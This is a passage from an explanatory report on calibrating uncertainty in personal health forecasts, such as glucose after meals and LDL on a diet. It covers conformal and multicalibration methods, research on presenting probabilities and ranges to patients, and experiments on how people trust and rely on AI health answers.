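Zhong and colleagues identify two causes. In some groups, forecast errors are larger, so a range that suits the population is too narrow, and more data of the same kind won't help. Other groups are too small to calibrate on their own. If a group has only five past cases, even a range based on the largest of the five errors covers a new case with a probability of only 5/6, or 83%. Calibrating each group separately fixes the first problem but often leaves too few cases in a group.

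Their repair has three steps:

1. Calibrate each group separately, so that groups with larger errors get wider ranges.
2. Divide the participants into ten parts and use errors from nine of them to calibrate ranges for the tenth, taking each error from a model that was not trained on that person. This raised the typical number of calibration cases per group from about 17 to 78.
3. If a group's range is still narrower than the population-wide one, use the population-wide one.

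The table shows coverage for some high-risk groups in the smaller study, where the target was 95%.

| Group | Test visits | One range for all | Separate ranges | Repaired ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 96% | 58% | 93% |
| Dementia severity score above 4 | 40 | 88% | 73% | 95% |
| Cognitive test score below 24 | 45 | 96% | 67% | 96% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 97% | 92% | 96% |

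Each row is based on few visits, so the individual percentages are rough. The broader pattern is stronger evidence. Compared with population-wide ranges, the repair raised coverage by 4.3 percentage points on average across the high-risk groups in both studies, and by 6.7 points for those at clinical risk. It did so partly by using wider ranges. To reach 90% coverage, the group with the highest severity scores needed ranges about twice as wide as the population's.

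The repair did not fully work for the rarest groups. Coverage sometimes remained slightly below target for people with two copies of APOE4 and for people with low cognitive scores, groups with fewer than 20 calibration cases. The hardest group was people who both carried APOE4 and had high severity scores. Population-wide 90% ranges covered only 64% of their visits. The repair raised this to 86%, and its 95% ranges covered 91%. This group had about 12 calibration cases, and recalculating past errors cannot guarantee 95% coverage with fewer than 19. An assistant will have the same problem with small groups of users, such as people over 80 who inject insulin.

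### Multicalibration

A user may be a woman, over 60 and in the habit of eating late, and a developer may want forecasts to be right on average for each of these groups. Multicalibration does this for probabilities. A model is multicalibrated on a list of groups if, for every group S on the list,

|average forecast in S − share of S in which the event happened| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The groups can overlap, and they can depend on the model itself, such as "everyone who was given a 20% chance".

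To build such a model, a developer checks each group and corrects any average forecast that is off, as when reconciling two models. Suppose an assistant gives women over 60 an average 20% chance of high glucose after late dinners, but their glucose is actually high after 30% of those dinners. The developer raises all these forecasts by 10 points. If these forecasts make up 5% of the total, the overall Brier score falls by 0.05 × 0.1², or 0.0005. The correction may make another group's average wrong, so the developer has to check every group again, but the process ends because the score can't keep falling forever.

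Roth and Tolbert explain that the data needed for multicalibration grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but much faster as the smallest group gets rarer. A developer can therefore use a long list of groups, as long as none is very small. Two models can be multicalibrated on the same list and still disagree about many people. Comparing them reveals a new group to add to the list, but no finite list narrows the groups to a single person.

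### Adjusting one person's range after every meal

For question A, an assistant can learn from the user's own results. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose widening the range after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a success. The method keeps a running setting, α_t, for the share of misses to allow at forecast number t. For a 90% target, it works like this:

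1. Start with α_t at 0.10, so the first range is an ordinary 90% range from past errors.
2. When the reading arrives, set err_t to 1 if it fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside.
3. Calculate the next setting as α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(0.10 − err_t), where γ is a step size that the developer chooses.
4. Use the new setting for the next range.

With γ at 0.05, a miss lowers the setting from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next range is a 94.5% range. A success raises the setting from 0.10 to 0.105. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, which matches a 90% target.

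The long-run guarantee holds however the user eats and however their body changes. After T forecasts, the actual share of misses differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). With γ at 0.05, that limit is 19 percentage points after 100 lunches and 1.9 after 1,000. With γ at 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, it is still 18 points after 1,000. Coverage will usually be closer to the target than these limits. They tested the method mainly on the volatility of share prices, where they had years of daily data. It kept coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while a method with a fixed setting did not.

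A single user's record is much shorter, which makes the step size hard to choose. For an erratic user from the opening example, the range starts at ±36 mg/dL and should be ±49. Among all users' errors, ±49 is about a 96% range, so the setting has to fall from 0.10 to about 0.04. With γ at 0.005, most of that change takes roughly 200 lunches. With γ at 0.05 it takes about 20, but the setting jumps around. From 0.04, one miss would take it to −0.005, and at any setting below zero the method gives an infinite range. A developer could cap the range, but would lose the guarantee. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later version that adapts to how fast conditions are changing.

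Even when the method works, it controls only the average miss rate over time. Ranges that are far too wide one week and far too narrow the next could still have a 10% miss rate overall.

### Counting one person's misses

For question A, the assistant can count a user's misses, but chance makes short records hard to interpret. If the range's true coverage is 90% and misses are independent, a user should have about three misses in 30 forecasts, but there is about a 7% chance of six or more. The table compares this user with an erratic one whose true coverage is 77%.

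| Forecasts | Misses that trigger an alert | Chance of an alert if coverage is 90% | Chance of an alert if coverage is 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 or more | 7% | 72% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 97% |
| 100 | 20 or more | 0.2% | 80% |

Twenty misses in 100 forecasts are therefore strong evidence that a user's range is too narrow. Six misses in 30 are weaker evidence and a reason to keep counting, especially for a company with many users. If 100,000 people all had calibrated 90% ranges, about 7,000 of them would still have six or more misses in their first 30 forecasts. The count can also show that a range is too wide. A true 90% range has three or fewer misses in 100 forecasts less than 1% of the time, but the steady users, whose ranges have 99% coverage, nearly always have that few.

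Misses are not always independent. A faulty sensor or a week of illness can cause several in a row, so 30 lunches may contain less information than the table assumes. If the user logs only simple meals, the count also doesn't show how often the range misses on complicated ones.

The reference class problem can also arise within one person's record. Suppose an assistant's 90% ranges missed for 10 of a user's 100 lunches, but eight of those misses came from the 20 lunches eaten in restaurants. Coverage was 97.5% at home and 60% in restaurants. The overall 90% figure is therefore wrong for this user's restaurant lunches, and the assistant has enough data to detect the difference.

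Collecting 30 results for question B would take seven and a half years, during which the user would get older and their weight and medication could change. Even then, the results would test only the forecasts of LDL, not the estimates of the diet's effect.

A ten-year heart attack forecast for one person can be checked against only one outcome. If one model gave the user a 10% risk and another gave 20%, a heart attack would favour the second model by only two to one. Ten years without a heart attack would favour the first by nine to eight, which is almost no evidence.

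For these questions, pooling results from different people can expose large errors fairly quickly. Höltgen calculates that if a method's predictions are off by 20 percentage points on average across a population, the error would look smaller than 5 points in fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500. But the developer has to decide whose results to pool, because a check on all users could miss an error that affects only people who have just started a statin.

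## Choosing what to say and how to say it

Past results show how much to trust a forecast for one user, or at least for people like them. The table lists the kinds of answer the assistant can give, from most to least personal. The assistant should give the first one that its evidence supports.

| Kind of answer | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A personal forecast with a range | At least nine earlier forecasts for this user in similar conditions, with their results | "About 150 mg/dL, and between 100 and 200 nine times out of ten" |
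| A figure for similar people, labelled as such | Too few results from the user, but enough from people like them | "In a trial of this diet, LDL fell by 12 mg/dL on average" |
| A direction only | Good evidence of which way the value tends to move, but not of how far it moves in people like the user | "This diet usually lowers LDL, but I can't say by how much" |
| No forecast, and the measurement that would make one possible | None: there are no comparable cases, or a crucial input is missing | "I can't forecast this lunch until you log your insulin" |

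A 90% conformal range needs at least nine results, and 20 or more would be much safer. A user who asks question A every day can reach 20 within a month. The answer to question B will usually be a figure for similar people, because one person's blood tests accumulate too slowly.

The assistant needs evidence from an experiment, not just a pattern in users' records, even if it says only that a diet lowers a test result and not by how much. It should also make clear that this describes the diet's effect, and that the user's next result may still be higher.

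Geoffrey Fowler's request for a heart-health grade called for a refusal, because a grade doesn't refer to a particular event. The assistant could have offered instead to estimate his ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease once he supplied his blood pressure and cholesterol. When an assistant refuses, naming the missing measurements gives the user something to do next.

### How a threshold changes the answer

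Suppose a user who injects insulin asks where their glucose will be in an hour, and the assistant's best estimate is 95 mg/dL. Seven of 19 earlier forecasts for this user were off by more than 25 mg/dL. If glucose is lower than forecast in half of such errors, the chance that it will be below 70 is about 18%. "About 95" would sound reassuring, so the assistant should start with the risk of a low and suggest another check before the user drives or exercises. If the user thinks that missing a low is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary check, checking is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 5%.

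A threshold can also make the answer simpler. If the whole predicted range is below 180 mg/dL and the user only wants to stay below that, "you'll very probably stay under 180" is enough. If glucose is already low, the assistant should first tell the user to treat it and give the forecast later, as Roche's app does.

People have different thresholds for acting on a risk, so the same range can justify different decisions. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man with an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an uncertainty interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he may decide the risk is low enough to skip a biopsy. If he is 40 and healthy, the 10% upper limit may worry him enough to ask for more information. An assistant that doesn't know what the user will do with the forecast should ask.

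### The dispute over showing ranges to patients

Riley and colleagues want every model to come with ranges but don't want them shown to every patient by default. The patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, remembered a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival. Looking back, they wondered how reliable the figure was and thought that knowing its range might have changed the treatment. They called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of the uncertainty in a prediction, but accepted that some patients won't want the information and that it may not matter if only one treatment is available.

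These were conversations with volunteers, so they can't show how common such views are. Riley and colleagues also worry that ranges could make patients anxious or reduce their trust in doctors. Whether a range is too wide to be useful depends on the patient's situation, as with the two men considering a biopsy.

The main argument against showing ranges, which Riley and colleagues trace to the statisticians Kattan and Gerds, is that a probability already expresses uncertainty. If a doctor says that 30 of 100 people like you will die within five years, you don't know whether you will be one of the 30. Adding that the 30 could be from 20 to 40 may only confuse you.

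Bonner, Trevena and colleagues warn in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* that probability ranges can be unpleasant and hard to understand, and that researchers haven't yet found the best way to present them. They also describe ambiguity aversion, a tendency to avoid options whose probabilities are uncertain. An assistant that gave a range for a new diet but a single number for the user's usual one could therefore put the user off the new diet.

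This dispute is about ranges around probabilities, but question A is about a glucose level. A forecast of "150 mg/dL" expresses no uncertainty, so the objection that the forecast already includes it doesn't apply. The assistant should give a range for glucose or LDL by default. For a ten-year risk of a heart attack, "about 10 in 100 people like you" will often be enough. The assistant can save the range around that figure for users who ask, or for cases where the range includes the risk level at which they would choose differently.

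### Words, percentages and frequencies

The Making Numbers Meaningful project reviewed experiments, published up to 2020, that compared ways of giving health numbers to the public. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) reports that the project drew 1,119 findings about probabilities from 316 papers. An accompanying editorial, *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025), stresses that no format is best for every purpose. For example, a relative difference ("cuts your risk by a quarter") influences people's intentions more than the actual risks before and after ("from 8% to 6%"), but people calculate more accurately with the actual risks. An assistant that aims to inform should therefore give the actual risks.

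The evidence against using words alone is strong. The European Commission calls a side effect "common" if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 12 findings on such terms, people generally thought the side effect more likely when they read the word than when they read the numbers. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review of ten randomised trials, also found that words led people to overestimate the risk of side effects.

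It is harder to predict whether people will guess too high or too low with other words, such as "rare". Even "likely" has no fixed meaning. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche forecasts in Scotland, 54% of users took "likely" to mean 50% or less when they answered in frequencies, but only 16% to 18% did when they answered with a percentage or a degree of certainty.

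Adding words to a numeric probability may not help. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024), a systematic review, recommends giving words together with their numeric ranges, but Bonner and colleagues warn that the combination may make people overestimate risk. Ancker and colleagues found too little consistent evidence to settle the question, but moderate evidence that people prefer numbers, with or without words, to words alone. The safest choice for an assistant is to give the number and add words only to explain what the number means for the user.

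The choice between "10%" and "10 in 100" matters less. Drawing on six findings, Ancker and colleagues report strong evidence that the two formats make a risk seem equally large. Later experiments did find a difference. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, about 240 people read about possible side effects of a flu vaccine and an antidepressant. Frequencies led them to expect a higher risk than percentages did. The format accounted for roughly 8% and 7% of the variation left after allowing for the experiment's other factors (partial eta-squared of 0.083 and 0.072). *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* recommends "X in 100" over percentages, while Bonner and colleagues accept both.

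Some of this disagreement comes from different uses of the term "natural frequencies". Many writers use it for any statement like "10 in 100". Ancker and colleagues reserve it for linked counts from a single group, such as "of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease; of those 10, nine test positive". These linked counts are useful for working out what a test result means, which neither question A nor question B requires. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a trial with 329 participants, reported that people found natural frequencies much easier to understand than odds and likelihood ratios (r = 0.61, a large effect). The trial didn't compare natural frequencies with percentages.

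The clearest advice is to avoid "1 in X". Ancker and colleagues report strong evidence from 22 findings that "1 in 10" makes a risk seem larger than "10%" or "10 in 100" does. Two risks are also hard to compare when their values of X differ.

In any format, the assistant should say what it is counting. Bonner and colleagues describe a patient who is told that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. She might think she will have problems in 30% of her own sexual encounters, but the figure is the share of patients affected. A health-forecasting assistant can cause the opposite confusion, because some of its figures do come from one person's history. "A 30% chance of going above 180" could refer to the user's own lunches or to other people's. The assistant can avoid this ambiguity by saying, "You went above 180 after 6 of your last 20 lunches like this."

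### Numerical ranges compared with verbal caveats

A range and a vague warning both show that a number is uncertain, but they affect people differently. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group saw a statement that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

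The verbal caveat reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations. The range reduced it by 0.17, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The caveat also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, while the range had no detectable effect on it.

In a second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range. This did not significantly change how uncertain readers found the number, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. An assistant therefore can't assume that users will notice when a range is wide. It should tell them, or explain that the range includes both an ordinary rise and a high one.

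Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found similar results in a larger study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They showed 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate that 17% of people in their seventies with COVID-19 need hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% had at most a slight effect on trust in the number and no effect on trust in its source. Ranges also made little difference when another 2,309 people in the UK saw estimates of either current or future deaths. A caveat without numbers, however, could reduce trust in both the number and its source. These statistics described populations, and people may react differently to forecasts about their own health.

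The evidence from health research is less clear. Ancker and colleagues compared 12 findings on ranges and single figures. In five, showing the uncertainty made the risk seem larger or more worrying, and in the other seven it made no difference. They found only five results on trust, too few for a conclusion. In one of these, wide confidence intervals reduced credibility but narrow ones did not. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, an earlier review, reports that in several studies 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of the opposite.

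General disclaimers seem to have very little effect. In three findings, adding a statement such as "we cannot predict the future of any individual person" did not change how large or worrying a risk seemed.

### Pictures and people who find numbers difficult

An icon array can show a 10% probability as 100 small figures with 10 coloured. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues report strong support for pictures like this that show both affected and unaffected people. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), the project's other review of single probabilities, found that people remember the number better when the icons look like people than when they are blocks. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* found too little evidence to support animated or interactive graphics.

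Icon arrays suit events that either happen or don't. For a glucose level, a developer could instead use a dot plot of 20 similar lunches, with each dot placed at the reading that followed the lunch. The user could see the usual level and how often glucose passed 180 without interpreting a 90% range. This is a reasonable extension of the research on icon arrays, but those experiments don't show that it works, so the developer should test it.

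Pictures may especially help people who struggle with numbers. About 19% of adults in 23 OECD countries can at best count, sort and do basic arithmetic, according to Bonner and colleagues. In a study that CDC summarises, people's skill with numbers affected how well they read line graphs and pie charts, but not bar charts or pictographs (icon arrays). However, participants liked pictographs least, so asking users which picture they prefer won't show which one they understand.

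Other groups may also react differently to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups on breast cancer screening in which a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust. Women with more education were more accepting and generally wanted patients to see it. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, the format changed how risky women thought a hormone treatment was but did not significantly affect their hypothetical treatment decisions, whether their health literacy was low or high. A range that works for an app's early users, who may be unusually comfortable with numbers, could confuse many later users.

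### Showing doubt inside a long answer

Chatbots often surround a forecast with several paragraphs of explanation, and some of those statements may be wrong. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, describe a system that helps users decide which parts of a long answer to check. It works in four steps:

1. It picks out words, sentences, longer passages and links between statements that could be wrong.
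2. It estimates how likely each word, sentence or passage is to be factually supported, using signals recorded while the language model was writing. For links between statements, it uses a separate rating of how plausible the conflict is.
3. It highlights the doubtful parts and lists them with the most doubtful first.
4. When the user selects one, it explains the problem and suggests what to do, such as searching the web or asking another model.

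Eighteen people tested U-Lens on biographies and explanations of historical events or science. Each could make five checks on one answer with U-Lens and five on another with a simpler display, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. With U-Lens, they took an average of 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8 and wasted 0.13 checks on correct statements instead of 1.75. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly, compared with 62.5%, but that difference could easily arise by chance in such a small group.

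Six participants worried that jumping between highlights gave them a fragmented understanding of the text, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts carefully. Eight thought the explanations were too long or repetitive. In earlier interviews with 12 people, the researchers had found that users wanted to see the most doubtful points first and open further details only when needed.

The participants in the test were 18 to 26 years old, and none of the material was about their own health. U-Lens estimates whether a statement is true, not how much a person's glucose varies. It could flag a wrong trial result quoted in an answer to question B, but it couldn't give a range for the user's next blood test. The lesson for a health-forecasting assistant is to put the forecast and its main source of doubt first and keep the rest one tap away.

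### Poor and better replies to question A

Suppose a user has logged a pasta lunch and asks how high their glucose will be in an hour. The assistant has 19 earlier lunches to learn from, and its 90% range is 102 to 198 mg/dL. One poor reply relies on a blanket disclaimer:

> Your glucose will be 149.6 mg/dL an hour after lunch. Everyone is different, and this is not medical advice.

Another hedges in every sentence:

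> Your glucose may rise after this lunch, possibly fairly high. Pasta can affect some people more than others. You might want to keep an eye on your glucose.

This is better:

> I expect your glucose to be about 150 mg/dL, based on 19 of your own lunches. Nine times out of ten, I'd expect it to be between 100 and 200. That range is wide mainly because your glucose varies a lot from day to day, even after the same meal. A bigger portion would raise my forecast and a walk straight after lunch would lower it. If you're planning either, I can update the forecast.

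The disclaimer would be equally true whether the forecast was usually within 5 mg/dL or often off by 50, so it gives the user no information about this particular forecast. The decimal place suggests a precision that the assistant doesn't have, and it makes the number harder to remember. Ancker and colleagues cite a large study in which people recalled percentages best as whole numbers.

The hedged reply, by contrast, is too vague. Readings of 90 and 220 would both fit it, so the user learns nothing and nobody can show that it was wrong. The better reply states the uncertainty once and says how large it is, so the user can check it against later readings.

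If the assistant has data on only three of the user's earlier lunches, it should use other people's results instead and say so: "People who ate similar lunches averaged about 150, but I don't know yet how you respond." If the user injects insulin and there is a real chance of low blood sugar, the reply should begin with that risk.

### Poor and better replies to question B

Now return to the illustrative diet that lowered LDL by an average of 12 mg/dL in a trial. A user whose only blood test so far showed 130 mg/dL asks what their LDL will be after three months on it. A poor reply turns the average into a promise:

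> Changing your diet should bring your LDL down to 118 mg/dL. Results may vary, so please consult your doctor.

Hedging throughout is no better:

> A healthier diet may help to lower cholesterol in some people. You could see an improvement, although this might depend on many factors.

A better reply would be:

> My best guess is about 118 mg/dL, but your next test could easily be anywhere from 80 to 155. About 95 in 100 people starting from 130 should get a result in that range. I based this forecast on a trial of other people on this diet because I have only one test of yours. Most of the spread comes from ordinary variation between blood tests, not from the diet. A second test before you start would show whether 130 is typical for you and could change my forecast. Starting a statin would also change it.

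If the next test shows 135 mg/dL, a user who was promised 118 may conclude that the diet failed and give it up. Someone who read the better reply would know that one result can't show whether the diet worked. "Consult your doctor" may be sensible advice, but it doesn't explain what is uncertain or what the doctor could do about it. The doctor could order a second blood test both before the diet and at the end, which would narrow the range for the measured change from about ±35 to ±27 mg/dL.

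The better reply leaves out the range for the diet's own effect, because two ranges in one short answer would be easy to confuse. The assistant can give that range when the user asks what the diet itself will do. It should also keep the date of the blood test and the name of the trial where the user can find them, because the user may take the forecast to a doctor. For this reason, Xie, Liu and Liu propose in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* that such assistants state their data sources, dates and uncertainty, although nobody has yet tested the proposal in clinics.

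If the only trials of a diet involved people very different from the user, the assistant should predict only the direction of the change: "This diet will probably lower your LDL, but I can't say by how much." If the user started a statin last week, the assistant shouldn't use the next blood test to forecast the diet's effect. It could suggest that the user keep eating as they do now until a test shows what the statin has done, and then start the diet.

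## What users do with uncertain forecasts

A clearly worded forecast helps only if the user makes a better decision after reading it. Suppose an assistant answers question A with "about 190 mg/dL, and between 120 and 260 nine times out of ten." A user who takes extra insulin because of the 190 is relying on a number too uncertain to justify the dose. This is overreliance, as is acting on a wrong output. The opposite mistake is underuse, such as ignoring a well-founded warning of low glucose.

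Trust is an attitude, such as believing that an assistant is competent and honest, while reliance is what a person does with its output. Researchers often measure trust because they can do so with just a questionnaire, but lower trust can lead to worse decisions.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and reverses the rest. The user keeps 72 right answers and corrects two wrong ones, scoring 74. If a warning makes the user accept only 70% of both right and wrong answers, the score falls to 62. If a different warning lowers acceptance of only the wrong answers, from 90% to 50%, the score rises to 82. Trust might fall after either warning, and would probably fall further after the warning that lowered the score.

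When acceptance falls equally for right and wrong answers, the score falls by (2*p* − 1) times that drop, where *p* is the share of answers that are right. If *p* is one half, the score doesn't change. Several experiments use an AI that is right half the time, so any gain in accuracy in those experiments must come from people getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What a detailed warning does to trust

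Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed information about risks works better. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the standard disclaimer. The other 384 first read a set of cards, each describing a risk, with an example of a bad health answer and an explanation of what was wrong. The four versions of the cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models work.

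Everyone then read the same five scripted health conversations and filled in a questionnaire. On a five-point scale, average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (*d* = −0.45, interval −0.66 to −0.24). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (*d* = −0.26). Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect (P = 0.07).

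The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI, although Zhou and colleagues had also predicted that they would. Confidence averaged 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The cards' effects depended on what people already knew about AI. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those with the lowest scores on a two-question quiz about AI trusted AI most and were the most confident about when to use it. The cards lowered trust most among people with low scores and raised confidence only among those with high scores. These exploratory analyses also suggest that more confidence is not always better, since people who start out wrongly certain should become less certain.

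The participants also rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and a traditional web search for each of five tasks. The table shows how much the cards changed their preference for the chatbot.

| Task | Change in preference for the chatbot (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Help with living with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | −0.51 to −0.10 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
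| Therapeutic mental health support | −0.25 | −0.44 to −0.04 |
| Healthy lifestyle guidance | −0.11 | −0.30 to +0.09 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | −0.26 to +0.14 |

For mental health support, the study's main test fell just short of significance (P = 0.055). The cards had no detectable effect for lifestyle guidance, which includes advice on eating and is the closest of these tasks to question B. A general warning about AI may therefore do little for someone asking about a diet.

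The experiment measured attitudes a few minutes after a single exposure. Participants made no health decisions, so the experiment can't show whether the cards would have prevented a bad one. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. A health-forecasting assistant can be more specific, such as by asking the user to confirm a sensor reading with a finger-prick test before treating low blood sugar.

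### Doubt expressed inside the answer

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, measured what people did with an AI's answers. The researchers gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real 2023 chatbot responses. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two groups, half of its answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but…"). Participants could look up anything they liked.

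| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Reported using their own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people were nine percentage points more accurate than when it expressed none. The smaller gain from impersonal doubt could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two wordings. Even with first-person doubt, people did no better than those who had no AI, although this AI was unusually inaccurate, giving wrong answers half the time.

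Kim and colleagues added the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The most likely reason it helped is that it made people check. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing their own web search when the answer expressed doubt, compared with 23% when it didn't. Accuracy in that group was about the same for both kinds of answer, so people may also have become more careful with answers that sounded certain.

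First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system. Their intention to rely on it averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 when the AI expressed no doubt and 3.36 when it expressed impersonal doubt. A company that judges wording by how often users come back could therefore choose wording that prevents fewer mistakes.

Wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, and "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time. If a language model's choice of phrase is unrelated to how often it is right, its wording will strongly influence users without good reason.

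More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from an AI that was again right on half. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays:

- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning
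- the answer with its doubtful words shaded red

The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% without them. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so accuracy barely changed. The diagram didn't change how often people agreed, but it made them check less. They clicked on a source link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. None of the displays improved accuracy. The scores came from a small model, GPT-4o mini, and the researchers deliberately kept them even when they were overconfident, so the displays may have given people little useful information. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the scores were calculated, so it is hard to tell whether the level of detail caused the different results.

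### What readers infer from a fluent answer

Without an explicit signal, people are poor at judging which answers to doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question on academic subjects or trivia was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence, measured by the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People reading the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

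Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting wrong answers. This is another reason to keep a forecast short.

Steyvers and colleagues then used the ratings in which the model's wording happened to match its confidence to estimate what would happen if it always matched, with "I am not sure" appearing only when confidence was low. People's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they seldom knew enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. When they gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A user who correctly doubts a glucose forecast has the same problem unless the assistant also suggests something to do, such as checking the sensor again in 30 minutes.

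People can find medical answers convincing even when doctors doubt their accuracy. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 300 people in total, using questions from an online medical forum. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Four physicians rated answers from GPT-3, an early language model, and the researchers sorted them into high and low accuracy. In the second experiment, participants didn't know who had written each answer. On average, they rated the trustworthiness of low-accuracy AI answers at 4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for doctors' answers. They rated their willingness to follow the advice at 3.85 for the low-accuracy AI answers and 3.68 for the doctors' answers. Neither difference was statistically significant.

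These results are less alarming than the titles suggest. The low-accuracy group included answers that physicians had mostly marked "maybe", so not all were plainly wrong. Participants also found the doctors' hurried forum posts harder to understand, which may have lowered their ratings. Participants only imagined being the patient, so nobody followed any advice. The study does show that people without medical training can't be expected to notice a weak answer by reading it.

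### From one-off questions to daily forecasts

All these experiments used one-off questions. Kim, Villavicencio, Shekar and their colleagues used medical questions, Steyvers and colleagues used general knowledge questions, and Zhou and colleagues asked for opinions after a few scripted conversations. The results may not apply to daily forecasts.

People could look up the answers to Kim and colleagues' questions, but nobody can look up what their glucose will be in an hour. If expressions of doubt improved accuracy by sending people to other sources, they may help less with question A. A user who asks question A every day also sees the result each time, and after a month of lunches, that experience may influence reliance more than any choice of words. Question B is closer to the experiments because the user gets one answer and then waits three months.

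Two apps show what people with type 2 diabetes have done with forecasts of their own glucose. GlucOracle used meal photographs, rough nutrient estimates and finger-prick readings supplied by its users. It spent a week learning how a person responded, then began to predict their glucose after meals, according to Craig (2017), in *New App to Help Diabetics*. *Personal Health Oracle* (2019) reports a pilot test in an online diabetes group whose members were knowledgeable and comfortable with technology, and in a low-income community where diabetes was common, literacy was low and few people had much experience with apps.

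People in both communities used the forecasts to adjust their current meal and plan later ones. This suggests that personal forecasts can be useful to people other than technology enthusiasts. But a user can find forecasts useful and still follow one that is wrong. The pilot also did not establish when forecasts should appear, what form they should take or what they should focus on.

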